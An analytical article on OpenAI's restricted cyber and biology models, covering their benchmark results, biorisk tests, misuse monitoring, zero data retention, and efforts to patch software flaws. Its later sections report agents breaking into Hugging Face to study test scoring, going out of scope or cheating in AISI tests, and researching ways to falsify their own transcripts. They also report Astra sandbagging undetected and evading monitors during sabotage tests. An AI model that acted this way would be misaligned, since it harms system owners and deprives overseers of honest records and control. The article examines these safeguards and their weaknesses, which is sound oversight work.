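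The order stayed that way for almost three months, until OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber. From 3 September anyone could use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical, although strict filters blocked much of what it could do. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the newest specialised model that OpenAI had formally released to Red customers, was still rated only High.

Outside testing supports the view that Astra was a big advance. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes three sets of attack exercises that the security company Irregular ran in cooperation with OpenAI. The largest gain was on FrontierCyber, which uses real systems and groups challenges by how hard Irregular expects them to be. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), while Sol, the previous generation of general model, solved 34 (15%). Astra is also a general model, without the extra security training that the Cyber models get.

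OpenAI's own results for GPT-6 Cyber include an even larger gain over Sol. Using the same supporting software, GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws and Sol for 166, Bot Mutiny reports. But GPT-6 Cyber combines a newer general model with specialised training and fewer refusals, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

The public version of Astra therefore contains abilities that most of its users can't reach. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not make all of the model's security abilities equally accessible. Approved defenders have an advantage over the public mainly because OpenAI blocks some abilities for everyone else, and the advantage lasts only as long as the blocks work.

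Specialised training still makes some difference. A firm that mainly builds exploits would have good reason to want the model that succeeds more often on ExploitGym, but a defender who mostly reviews code and writes reports might do at least as well with a good general model through Blue.

### What GPT-Rosalind gains from its training

The comparison is simpler in biology because OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training GPT-5.5 further on life-sciences data and tested both models on the same tasks. The clearest gain for working scientists was on Labwork Bench, where GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. This test uses real laboratory protocols and measures whether a model can connect a change in the procedure to its effect on the result. Scientists need this ability to find out why an experiment failed or to improve one that worked. OpenAI used private data for the test,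 so neither model could have learned the answers in training.

The gains elsewhere were smaller. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.4% against GPT-5.5's 58.8% on LifeSciBench, a set of research tasks from practising scientists, and 27.5% against 25.1% on designing drug molecules. It was barely ahead on long genomics analyses, at 21.6% against 20.4%, but it used 31% fewer tokens, making it cheaper to run. A drug company would notice the improvement, although GPT-5.5 could already do most of what the new model did.

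OpenAI also ran six tests of abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon, and included GPT-5.5 Pro, the more widely available general model, for comparison. The figures below are from OpenAI's system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Higher scores mean greater ability.

| Risk test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ProtocolQA**: finding serious errors in common published protocols | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.73% |
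| **TroubleshootingBench**: finding realistic errors in scientists' own unpublished protocols | 53.31% | 44.1% | 49.58% |
| **Biorisk knowledge**: obscure facts relevant to making a biological threat | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.67% |
| **Virology troubleshooting**: finding out why experiments on viruses fail | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.34% |
| **Protein binding**: picking out the protein that attaches to its target | 3.13% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
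| **DNA design**: beating a free program at designing DNA sequences | 13.64% | 13.82% | 16.5% |

GPT-5.5 Pro did better than the restricted model on four of the six tests. Two of those leads are less than one percentage point and could easily be chance. The lead in virology is about four points, and it matters more because a virus is the most likely cause of a pandemic.

OpenAI writes that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every test except virology. But in OpenAI's own figures, the restricted model also scored slightly lower on ProtocolQA and DNA design. The difference on ProtocolQA is about one question out of 108.

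Among the risk tests, GPT-Rosalind improved most on TroubleshootingBench, where it beat GPT-5.5 by nine points and GPT-5.5 Pro by almost four. The test asks three questions about each of 52 protocols. It measures nearly the same ability as Labwork Bench, where OpenAI counts higher scores as a benefit. The training that made GPT-Rosalind more useful in a laboratory therefore also improved the troubleshooting skill that OpenAI suspects novice weapon-makers lack, which seems hard to avoid.

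Because of this gain, looser permissions explain most, but not all, of the difference between the restricted and public models in biology. The restricted model was no better than GPT-5.5 Pro at answering questions about viruses, but OpenAI still kept it from the public, largely because it refuses less.

### Two tests of biological design

Knowledge and troubleshooting help someone follow an existing method. The last two tests in the table deal with making something new, which is closer to the definition of the Critical level.

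Many proteins work by attaching to a particular place on another protein. Design software can propose new proteins that should attach there, but most of them fail in the laboratory. OpenAI used the protein-binding test to find out whether a model could pick out the ones that work, using expert knowledge that the software lacks.

Each problem has five candidate proteins designed to attach to the same place on the same target. The five are at least 85% similar, and AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, gives all of them a high score. Only one attached to the target in experiments. The model gets the predicted structures, a computer and a web browser, but isn't told how many of the five attached. OpenAI used results for 43 target proteins and gave each model four tries per problem.

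OpenAI set 50% as the level for concern. It reasons that errors compound across the many steps of a biological project, so one unreliable step can ruin it. A five-step project in which each step works half the time succeeds only about 3% of the time. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 solved 3.13% of the problems, far below the level for concern, and the general models solved fewer.

The low score partly results from the test's format. Someone who knew that exactly one protein worked and picked one at random would be right at least once in four tries 59% of the time, which is above OpenAI's threshold. The models probably often named several proteins, or none. Hiding the number of working proteins makes the test realistic, since a scientist wouldn't know it either. But a model might improve its score a lot by learning that working designs are rare, without understanding proteins any better.

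The DNA design test uses transcription factors, which are proteins that attach to DNA and turn genes up or down. The model gets a random DNA sequence of 3,000 letters and has to change it so that a particular transcription factor attaches as strongly as possible. OpenAI used 11 of these proteins, with 50 starting sequences for each. Specialised AI models then score the result by predicting how strongly the protein attaches.

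The test compares the model with Ledidi, a simple program that anyone can download. OpenAI would be concerned if a model beat Ledidi 80% of the time, because the model would then offer something that free software doesn't. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 beat Ledidi 13.64% of the time, so in June a malicious user who wanted to design such sequences would usually have been better off with Ledidi.

Both results are reassuring, but they are from June and models have improved since. On 24 November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described laboratory tests of proteins designed by its general models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reported that GPT-6.2 designed very small proteins to attach to five human proteins, and that 35 of the 322 tested by a partner (10.9%) did so. Specialist tools still handled some key steps. The task was also different,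 because the model produced its own designs instead of choosing among five very similar ones.

This experiment exposes a weakness in the 50% threshold. A low success rate is a serious obstacle when each attempt takes weeks and the next step depends on it, but much less so when a laboratory can make several hundred designs at once, test them all and keep the few that work. An 11% success rate is quite useful to a well-equipped laboratory but would be useless to a novice who can't test the designs.

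OpenAI also changed the tests in its October addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6, keeping the four on knowledge and troubleshooting but replacing the two on design with four others. One covers the shells of adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapy, and another covers the function of the human enzyme SHP2. A third covers how coronaviruses enter cells through ACE2, the protein that the Covid-19 virus attaches to. The last covers how viruses that infect bacteria evolve alongside plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria carry. The coronavirus test is much closer to a real pandemic threat than DNA design was, so the June scores are a poor guide to how OpenAI now judges the risk.

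### The risk ratings

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical in cybersecurity and rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High in biology. GPT-Rosalind-6 is probably High too, since GPT-6 Astra, the strongest general model when it came out, stayed at High in biology. The test results fit this difference between the fields. GPT-6 Cyber succeeds at nearly half of ExploitGym's exploit tasks, while GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was far from the thresholds on the two design tests.

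GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 have the same ratings as the general models they came from, so the ratings are too coarse to show what the specialised training adds. OpenAI rated even Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family, High in both fields.

The evidence behind the cyber ratings is also more direct than the evidence behind the biology ratings. OpenAI can let a model attack a copy of a real program in an isolated environment and see whether the attack works. In biology, it relies on questions, predictions and harmless substitutes, because it can't have a model make a dangerous virus to see whether the virus spreads.

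Some newer tests are designed to be closer to the real danger. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms and check the results. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory, and the model had to design the experiments, run the instruments and recover from mistakes without further guidance. This is close to one of OpenAI's definitions of Critical, a model that creates a threat with no human involved. But OpenAI hasn't yet decided what result would be worrying.

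In another exercise, OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. SecureBio, which tested the same model independently, found it highly capable in biology but saw no distinct jump over earlier models. Both findings fit a rating of High. However, the two experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker who lacks specialised knowledge and is looking for ideas. An expert who already had an idea and wanted help with the details might get much more from the model.

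### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence about real laboratory work comes from a 2025 randomised trial by the research group Active Site. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on tasks that imitate viral rescue, the process of producing a live virus from its genetic material. The two groups' success rates did not differ significantly.

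This is decent evidence that mid-2025 models gave novices little practical help, when OpenAI was already applying its High safeguards in biology. One common explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and that a chatbot can't easily put into words. If that is the main obstacle, better models won't help novices much.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later analysis of the participants' notebooks and AI conversations by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, weakens this explanation. It looked at a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and then join them in the laboratory. Choosing them needed only a computer, so an AI model should have been able to help.

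In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group requested the right pieces and 12 finished the task, which implies a 21% success rate for the hands-on step. But many had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. By the new count, only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on step could be as high as 41%.

The AI models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They concede that the people who used the wrong DNA might have failed in the lab anyway. Still, repeating the trial with current models could well show a larger effect.

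Even repeating the trial with novices would reveal little about GPT-Rosalind's customers, who are mostly trained scientists. They already know how to handle cells and samples and would notice some of the errors that misled the participants. An expert might gain less from a model than a novice because they already know more, or gain more because they can ask better questions, recognise a good answer and carry it out. The trial can't show which is true, and the Critical level in biology depends partly on what a model enables an expert to do.

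A better test would give experienced scientists a hard but harmless task and randomly assign some of them GPT-Rosalind-6, others a public model, and the rest neither. Comparing the first two groups would also most directly measure what access to the restricted model adds. OpenAI already promised in its June action plan to run trials with experts.

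## How approved users and their AI agents are watched

A restricted model answers most of what an approved user asks, so OpenAI depends heavily on detecting misuse afterwards. If vetting missed a user's harmful purpose, OpenAI can deal with that user by closing the account. But an honest user's AI agent may also attack a system that nobody authorised it to touch, and preventing this requires controls that stop the agent before it acts.

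### Signals of misuse

OpenAI has described its monitoring for biology in the most detail. In the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 system card, OpenAI says it looks for signs of weapons work, malicious hacking and unauthorised access, and for use that differs materially from the purpose it approved. It combines automated classifiers, indicators about the account or organisation, information from the customer and sometimes review by a specialist.

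The classifiers sort activity by risk. Because GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has no real-time blocking, they can only raise an alert.

OpenAI doesn't list the account indicators it uses. Obvious candidates would be a login from an unfamiliar country or a sudden jump in requests, either of which could expose a stolen account even if every question looked innocent. Customers also provide information, including the reports of suspected misuse that their contracts require. Specialists can make judgments that are hard for software, such as whether a series of experiments makes sense for a vaccine.

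OpenAI also makes monitoring a condition of Daybreak access, but it gave much less detail when it introduced Blue and Red in August, and said it was still working on improvements. Monitoring security work is difficult because an authorised attack looks almost exactly like a real one. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Together the questions suggest preparation for a break-in, but a penetration tester might ask them in the same order.

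A security tester, unlike an intruder, has permission from the system's owner, but that permission is usually in a contract that OpenAI never sees. OpenAI may have to ask the customer for proof to tell the two apart.

### Comparing biology work with its approved purpose

A GPT-Rosalind customer may do only the research described in its approved application, so OpenAI can check the customer's activity against that description. OpenAI considers both the activity's risk and its apparent purpose.

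If scientists at a company approved to develop drugs for an inherited muscle disease start asking how a respiratory virus adapts to new hosts, OpenAI has a reason to investigate, even if each question is ordinary virology. The same questions would be expected from a laboratory approved to develop vaccines against that virus. Comparing users' questions with their approved work therefore works well for customers with narrow, harmless projects, but badly for those approved to study dangerous viruses, where a malicious scientist could do the most damage.

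OpenAI also tries to monitor each customer for new groups of users, changes in how they reach the model, lapses in access controls and unfixed security problems. A university laboratory that shares its access with another department may mean no harm, but OpenAI then no longer knows who is using the model.

How closely OpenAI can review any of this depends on how the customer has set up the model. A scientist who signs in to ChatGPT has an individual account. If the institution builds its own tool on the API, the tool may send every scientist's questions through one connection, so OpenAI may only be able to identify the institution. If OpenAI also doesn't keep the questions, a specialist can't review them. This is probably why OpenAI promises specialist review only "where available".

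### From a request for information to revocation

When activity looks suspicious but ambiguous, OpenAI can monitor the customer more closely or ask for an explanation. It can also restrict access or require the customer to fix a security or governance problem. The most severe response is to revoke access to GPT-Rosalind. For confirmed malicious hacking, OpenAI may also ban the account.

The milder responses matter because many alerts about a vaccine laboratory will probably be false alarms, and revoking access would interrupt legitimate research. But asking a customer for an explanation takes time and warns a malicious customer. OpenAI gives no deadline in the system card for its review or for the customer's reply.

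OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to become more cautious with users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, so the model refuses them a wider range of dual-use requests. This partly solves the problem that trained refusals are hard to tighten for a single customer. OpenAI describes this as a general feature of Astra, so it is unclear how the company uses it for approved defenders.

### Zero data retention and third-party platforms

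Under zero data retention, OpenAI doesn't keep a customer's requests or the model's answers, so its staff can't review them later. There is a legal exception for images that may show child sexual abuse. Banks and hospitals often need zero data retention to meet their own obligations. Security researchers have another reason to want it, because their requests may describe unfixed flaws and a stored copy would be valuable to a thief.

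Automated checks still run on each request, but without a history they can't connect the two conversations in Houze's example. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists other patterns they could miss, such as a user repeatedly probing the safeguards or an agent continuing after the user tells it to stop.

OpenAI may also know little about the user, the model's working environment, or the purpose of a request when a customer reaches the model through a third-party platform. When it released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, OpenAI warned that access to permissive cyber models "may come with limitations", especially for customers with zero data retention, and particularly when they used third-party platforms. It did not specify the limitations.

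The rule for GPT-6 Cyber is stricter. According to PyTorchKR, customers with zero data retention must turn on Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI was still testing with early customers in August.

Private Safety Processing lets automated systems examine related requests together without showing them to OpenAI's staff. The content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store it on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. When the system finds a worrying pattern, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act. Customers who want to appeal can check their own records and choose what to share.

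| Arrangement | What automated checks can compare | What OpenAI's staff can see after an alert |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI keeps the content** | Single requests and patterns across many | The content, if OpenAI reviews it |
| **Zero data retention alone** | One interaction at a time | The type of activity |
| **Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing** | Patterns across related interactions | The category and severity, plus anything the customer chooses to share |

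This recovers much of the ability to detect patterns, but not the human judgement. A Red customer's ordinary work could trigger an alert about serious exploit development. An honest firm can clear this up by showing OpenAI its contract and the relevant requests, but the process relies on the firm to investigate itself, and a dishonest one would have no reason to share anything incriminating.

Anthropic first announced that it would require 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, and Axios quotes its admission that the decision would probably be unpopular and could hurt its business. It later planned to let companies with zero-retention policies keep the records themselves or with certain cloud providers. Both companies have therefore moved towards making customers hold the records. This seems a decent compromise for general models, but there is a stronger case for letting a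 human investigator read flagged requests when a model is as dangerous as GPT-6 Cyber.

### When an agent goes beyond its instructions

Vetting users does not stop an agent from misbehaving while it works for an honest user. In July, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face without any malicious user telling them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automated scoring worked. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

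The UK AI Security Institute has seen less dramatic examples in its tests. The institute counts an agent as cheating if the agent pursues its goal through an action that is out of scope or explicitly prohibited. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that every model the institute tested tried to cheat at least sometimes, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. Sol is one of the models Blue users get.

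In another exercise, which began on 25 July, the institute told agents to break into three connected simulated environments. The instructions listed the networks they could attack and several systems they could not. The institute still found 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. According to OpenAI, Sol caused two of them and another company's models caused the rest.

### Isolation, scope and automatic review

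OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to sensitive live systems or the open internet, and to test its barriers regularly. It also advises them to specify which systems and actions they have authorised. Customers can enforce those limits through permission settings in Codex, so the limits don't depend on the agent following its instructions.

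Codex also has an auto-review mode for actions that need permissions beyond the sandbox. An automatic check evaluates each such action before the agent carries it out, and can block those with a significant risk of destruction. OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak customers to use this mode instead of full-access mode, and recommends extra monitoring and human oversight for riskier work.

Suppose a security firm authorises an agent to test a copy of a hospital's booking system. Inside the copy, the agent finds a password that also opens the hospital's real patient database. Using the password may look like progress towards the agent's goal, but it would be a break-in. Well-chosen permission settings would stop the agent from connecting to the database. If the firm forgot to set that limit, auto-review might still catch the attempt.

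These protections have gaps. In August OpenAI encouraged auto-review through default settings but did not require it. Organisations can adapt the review policy to each job, but a careless firm can also loosen it. A firm that uses its own software through the API needs to build equivalent checks. When a client has hired a tester to attack a live website, the agent has to reach that website and can't be completely isolated, so safety depends mostly on the other controls.

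With Astra, OpenAI also began automatically monitoring outside customers' agents whenever they use tools. The monitoring checks for misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful or unauthorised actions that the user didn't intend. Its design is similar to that of OpenAI's internal system, which alerts staff who can stop the work. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra, so the same monitoring probably covers it.

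### The honeypot test

OpenAI also tries to train models that need to be stopped less often. It measures whether this works with ExploitGym Honeypot, the test it based on the Hugging Face incident. A honeypot is a system set up as bait. The easy targets in this test are supporting services around the model's task, and attacking any of them counts as a violation.

Riley reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of scope in 5.51% of graded runs (about one in 18) and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07% (about one in 1,400). OpenAI measured the GPT-6 Cyber rate without the safety instructions it gives the model in deployment. When it added those instructions, it observed no violations.

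That is a very large improvement in three months, but even a rate of 0.07% can matter when customers run many agents. If every run were independent and as tempting as the test, a firm that ran GPT-6 Cyber 1,000 times would have about an even chance of at least one violation. With GPT-5.6-Cyber, it should expect about 55 violations. These figures are not forecasts, because most real tasks are probably less tempting than the test.

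The test can't show whether the safety instructions helped unless OpenAI used many more runs than the minimum needed to observe a rate of 0.07%, which is about 1,300. If it used only 1,300 runs with the instructions, zero violations would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.2%.

The test also covers only one kind of mistake, attacking an easy target nearby. An agent could also damage a system it has permission to test, or misunderstand a vague instruction about scope. OpenAI added a similar warning to Astra's system card six days after publishing it, saying that not observing failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

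OpenAI now also runs the honeypot test on general models. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, includes the honeypot test and a test of whether the model respects auto-review. Testing general models is sensible because most approved defenders use them through Blue.

### Agents that are harder to monitor

OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. This reasoning can reveal a plan to break the rules before the agent carries it out. But OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence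 that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking reasoning.

These tests were adversarial, and OpenAI concludes that Astra behaves better overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Weaker detection could explain some of that difference, since a model that reveals less in its reasoning may trigger fewer flags.

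Records of an agent's actions may not be fully reliable either. METR found that agents in the July incident had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts. A customer should therefore keep its logs where the agent can't edit them. This is especially important under zero data retention, when the customer may hold the only detailed record.

### No public cases of misuse

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed any misuse by an approved Daybreak or GPT-Rosalind user, or any revocation for misuse. Some Blue users did lose access, but that was because OpenAI made an error in verifying identities.

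This is only weak evidence that the programmes are safe. Daybreak has approved so many organisations that it would be slightly surprising if none of them had broken the rules. OpenAI may have handled violations privately, or its monitoring may have missed them. A skilled attacker using an account with zero data retention would be particularly hard to catch.

OpenAI could disclose more without naming customers, as Anthropic did in its misuse report. The most useful figures would be how many alerts led to a human review, how many reviews ended in revoked access, and how long OpenAI took to respond after the first suspicious request. If OpenAI had revoked no one's access, that would be fairly reassuring after hundreds of careful reviews, but it would mean very little if specialists could rarely read the requests.

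## What defenders have gained, and how long a defence takes

OpenAI accepts the risk of approving the wrong person because it expects early access to put defenders ahead of attackers. There is good evidence that its models help people find serious software flaws much faster. The evidence that people also fix them faster is weaker, and nobody appears to have published a measured benefit in biology.

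### From a flaw found to a flaw fixed

OpenAI conceded in June that vulnerability reports "on their own, do not protect anyone". Somebody has to confirm that each flaw is real, report it to the people who maintain the software, and write and test a repair, called a patch. The maintainers then release the patch, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. Until they do, an attacker who learns of the flaw can still use it against them.

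The largest numbers come from Codex Security, OpenAI's code-scanning tool, which the company credits with helping to fix more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws. OpenAI says the tool scanned over 30,000 codebases between March and June. Human reviewers marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and an automatic check classified over 500,000 as fixed. These figures count repairs and not just discoveries. But a finding can be trivial, and the automatic count is about seven times the human one, so the 3,000 serious flaws are probably the best guide to the benefit.

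The repairs made with Codex Security are weak evidence that restricted access helps defenders, though. Developers use the tool to scan their own code, which mostly doesn't require a model that writes exploits, and OpenAI did not say how many of the repairs needed a restricted model.

The Chrome flaw with the public identifier CVE-2026-15903 is a clearer case, because OpenAI found it with a restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and Google fixed it. The flaw was in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, which speeds up programs by leaving out safety checks that seem unnecessary. V8 wrongly left out a check when converting values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become a very large number. If a program used that number to pick an item from a list, V8 could treat a position outside the list as valid. An attacker could then read or overwrite memory that belonged to something else.

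GPT-5.6-Cyber found a second flaw, which let an attacker escape the barrier around that memory. OpenAI's researchers confirmed both flaws and reported them to Google. OpenAI announced that Google had fixed CVE-2026-15903 but did not say whether Google had fixed the second flaw.

In the same August post, OpenAI reported bigger discoveries by GPT-5.6-Cyber that were not as close to being fixed. The model had found at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, three critical flaws in a popular database, and over 400 flaws in an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls what all other programs may do. OpenAI was still working with Daybreak partners and open-source developers to disclose and fix them.

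GPT-6 Cyber produced still larger results in November. Bot Mutiny reports that it found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and showed that 30 known problems were worse than people had thought. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the 81 as high severity. This is some of the best evidence for the restricted models, because the rating came from the people who had to do the repairs. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) adds that OpenAI suggested fixes and that Mozilla has begun distributing updates. It is unclear how many of the 81 repairs had reached users when that article was published.

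### The Linux patches

The Linux kernel is a harder test of whether repairs can keep up. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated system in which some agents search the code for possible flaws and others analyse them. Later stages confirm each flaw, assess whether an attacker could exploit it, and write a patch. One run confirmed and wrote patches for 948 exploitable flaws, at an API cost of $1.2 million. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw.

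All 948 allow local privilege escalation, which means that someone with a limited account on a machine can take full control of it. An attacker without an account would first need another way to get in. According to Bot Mutiny, the model reproduced 1,724 flaws in total, so it built working exploits for about 55% of them.

Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, reports that people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws. For those flaws, defenders probably gained mainly proof of the danger and a proposed repair. The word "patched" in the headline overstates the result, because the patches OpenAI's system generated protect nobody until the maintainers accept them and users install them. OpenAI reports that the maintainers were moving quickly.

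They have good reason to check each patch first. In the podcast episode *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet discusses research he co-authored, which found that half of AI-written patches don't work. OpenAI's system may do better, since anyone with a working exploit can run it again on the repaired code. But a patch that stops one exploit can still leave another route open or break something that used to work.

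Linux maintainers were already busy. AI tools caught most of the bugs in recent releases, and TechSpot reports that the count of numbered flaws could pass 2,000 with version 7.3. Most of these flaws are low priority or affect obsolete drivers, the programs that run particular hardware. Earlier in 2026 the maintainers deleted some old drivers and all the code for ISDN, an old digital telephone system. Deleting code that hardly anyone needs removes all its flaws and leaves no patches to review.

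Smaller projects have even less capacity. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used open-source projects. In 94% of them, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. OpenAI therefore started Patch the Planet in June with the security firm Trail of Bits. It pays experts to check the models' findings, remove duplicates and prepare patches before anything reaches a maintainer. In the first five days, they found hundreds of issues to review and merged dozens of patches.

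| Software | What OpenAI's models found | What was fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Code scanned by Codex Security** | OpenAI gave no total for serious flaws | More than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws |
| **Chrome's V8** | Two flaws that work together | Google fixed CVE-2026-15903 |
| **Firefox** | 81 unknown high-severity flaws | Mozilla has begun distributing fixes |
| **Linux kernel** | 948 flaws with working exploits | OpenAI generated patches; maintainers were working through them |
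| **First Patch the Planet projects** | Hundreds of issues for review | Dozens of merged patches |

Some evidence also suggests that the restricted models save experts time. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish vulnerability research that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. SpecterOps is one of OpenAI's partners, and vulnerability research is no longer the slowest step.

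### The race to patch PHP

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, known together as PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, someone without an account could use the flaws to run code on a web server. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), if a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, one of the flaws could cause PHP to leave half-prepared data behind, later treat it as valid, and corrupt its own memory.

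The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024 but couldn't exploit them, so nobody fixed them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that the small team of maintainers had known about the problem. In 2026, the research firm Calif used AI to build working exploits. AI therefore helped partly by showing that old bugs people had judged harmless needed urgent fixes.

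OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, and that another firm, Wiz, found it independently. OpenAI then led a two-month effort in which PHP's maintainers, security companies and others prepared protections before the public announcement. Large web hosts could install fixes early, so millions of sites didn't have to wait for their owners to act.

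Even with that help, the repair was slow. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation blamed a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus, which held up work on one flaw for months. The developers had to release the fixes earlier than planned because the flaws' identifiers had leaked.

Some attackers began exploiting the flaws before the fixes were released. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days earlier, and Whittaker notes that Amazon also saw exploitation before the release. Those attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws on their own.

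After the release, attackers tried far more often than they succeeded. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) tracks attacks against sensors that the company places on the internet. By 28 October it had recorded 209,276 attempts, but only two worked against the company's deliberately vulnerable sensors, both from the same address. The first of these came more than six days after the flaws became public, which gave useful time to anyone still installing the fix.

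Skilled attackers still did damage. In *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, Corvin (2026) reports that hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls and broke into a network connected to the US government. This is compatible with Whittaker's judgement that coordinated disclosure averted a wave of mass hacking, because preventing mass attacks doesn't protect every valuable target. Whittaker also credits luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit.

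On 19 November PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, including one left by October's incomplete patch, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Organisations that had hurried to update in October had to update again four weeks later.

### How long a cyber head start has to last

The PHP case supports early access for defenders, but it also suggests a discovery doesn't stay secret for long. Wiz found the same flaws independently of Calif, and at least one group of attackers was exploiting them before the fix. Defenders benefited mainly because they coordinated before the announcement. If a firm had used a restricted model to find the flaws and told only its own customers, it would have protected far fewer people.

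A head start has to last long enough for users to install the patch, and that time varies widely. Browsers such as Chrome and Firefox usually update themselves, so a few weeks of early access can be enough to find a flaw, fix it and protect most users. PHP runs on servers managed by many different people, and Arghire found that many of those servers run outdated versions. Even two months of preparation left many of them exposed. Updating equipment in factories and water systems can take years, because operators often can't switch it off.

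Releasing a patch also makes unpatched machines easier to attack, because anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then build an exploit for it. Judging by its ExploitGym score, GPT-6 Cyber can often do this kind of work. Keeping such a model from attackers is therefore especially valuable in the days after a patch comes out, when the flaw is public but many users haven't updated.

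The costs also favour attackers once they have comparable models. OpenAI spent $1.2 million to find the 948 Linux flaws, or about $1,300 each. The maintainers have to fix all of them, while an attacker needs only one that works on the target's machine. At that average cost, finding one would be well within a small criminal group's budget.

If that day is coming soon, approved defenders should concentrate on the widely used software that takes longest to update. They should also look for new flaws only as fast as maintainers can fix them, because attackers would want to steal a list of unrepaired flaws.

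### Why a vaccine takes longer

Once Google has fixed a flaw in Chrome, it can copy the fix at almost no cost and send it around the world within days. A vaccine maker has to produce every dose, show that the vaccine is safe in healthy people, and get it to clinics, often while keeping it very cold.

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took about 11 months to develop and authorise, even though governments spent heavily and everyone hurried. The virus's genome became public on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design two days later. They needed another 63 days to make a small batch, test it and give the first volunteer an injection, on 16 March. Early trials checked safety and compared doses, and a trial of about 30,000 people began in late July. The United States authorised the vaccine on 18 December.

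Design took two days out of 342. If an AI model had designed the vaccine instantly, the world would have gained those two days.

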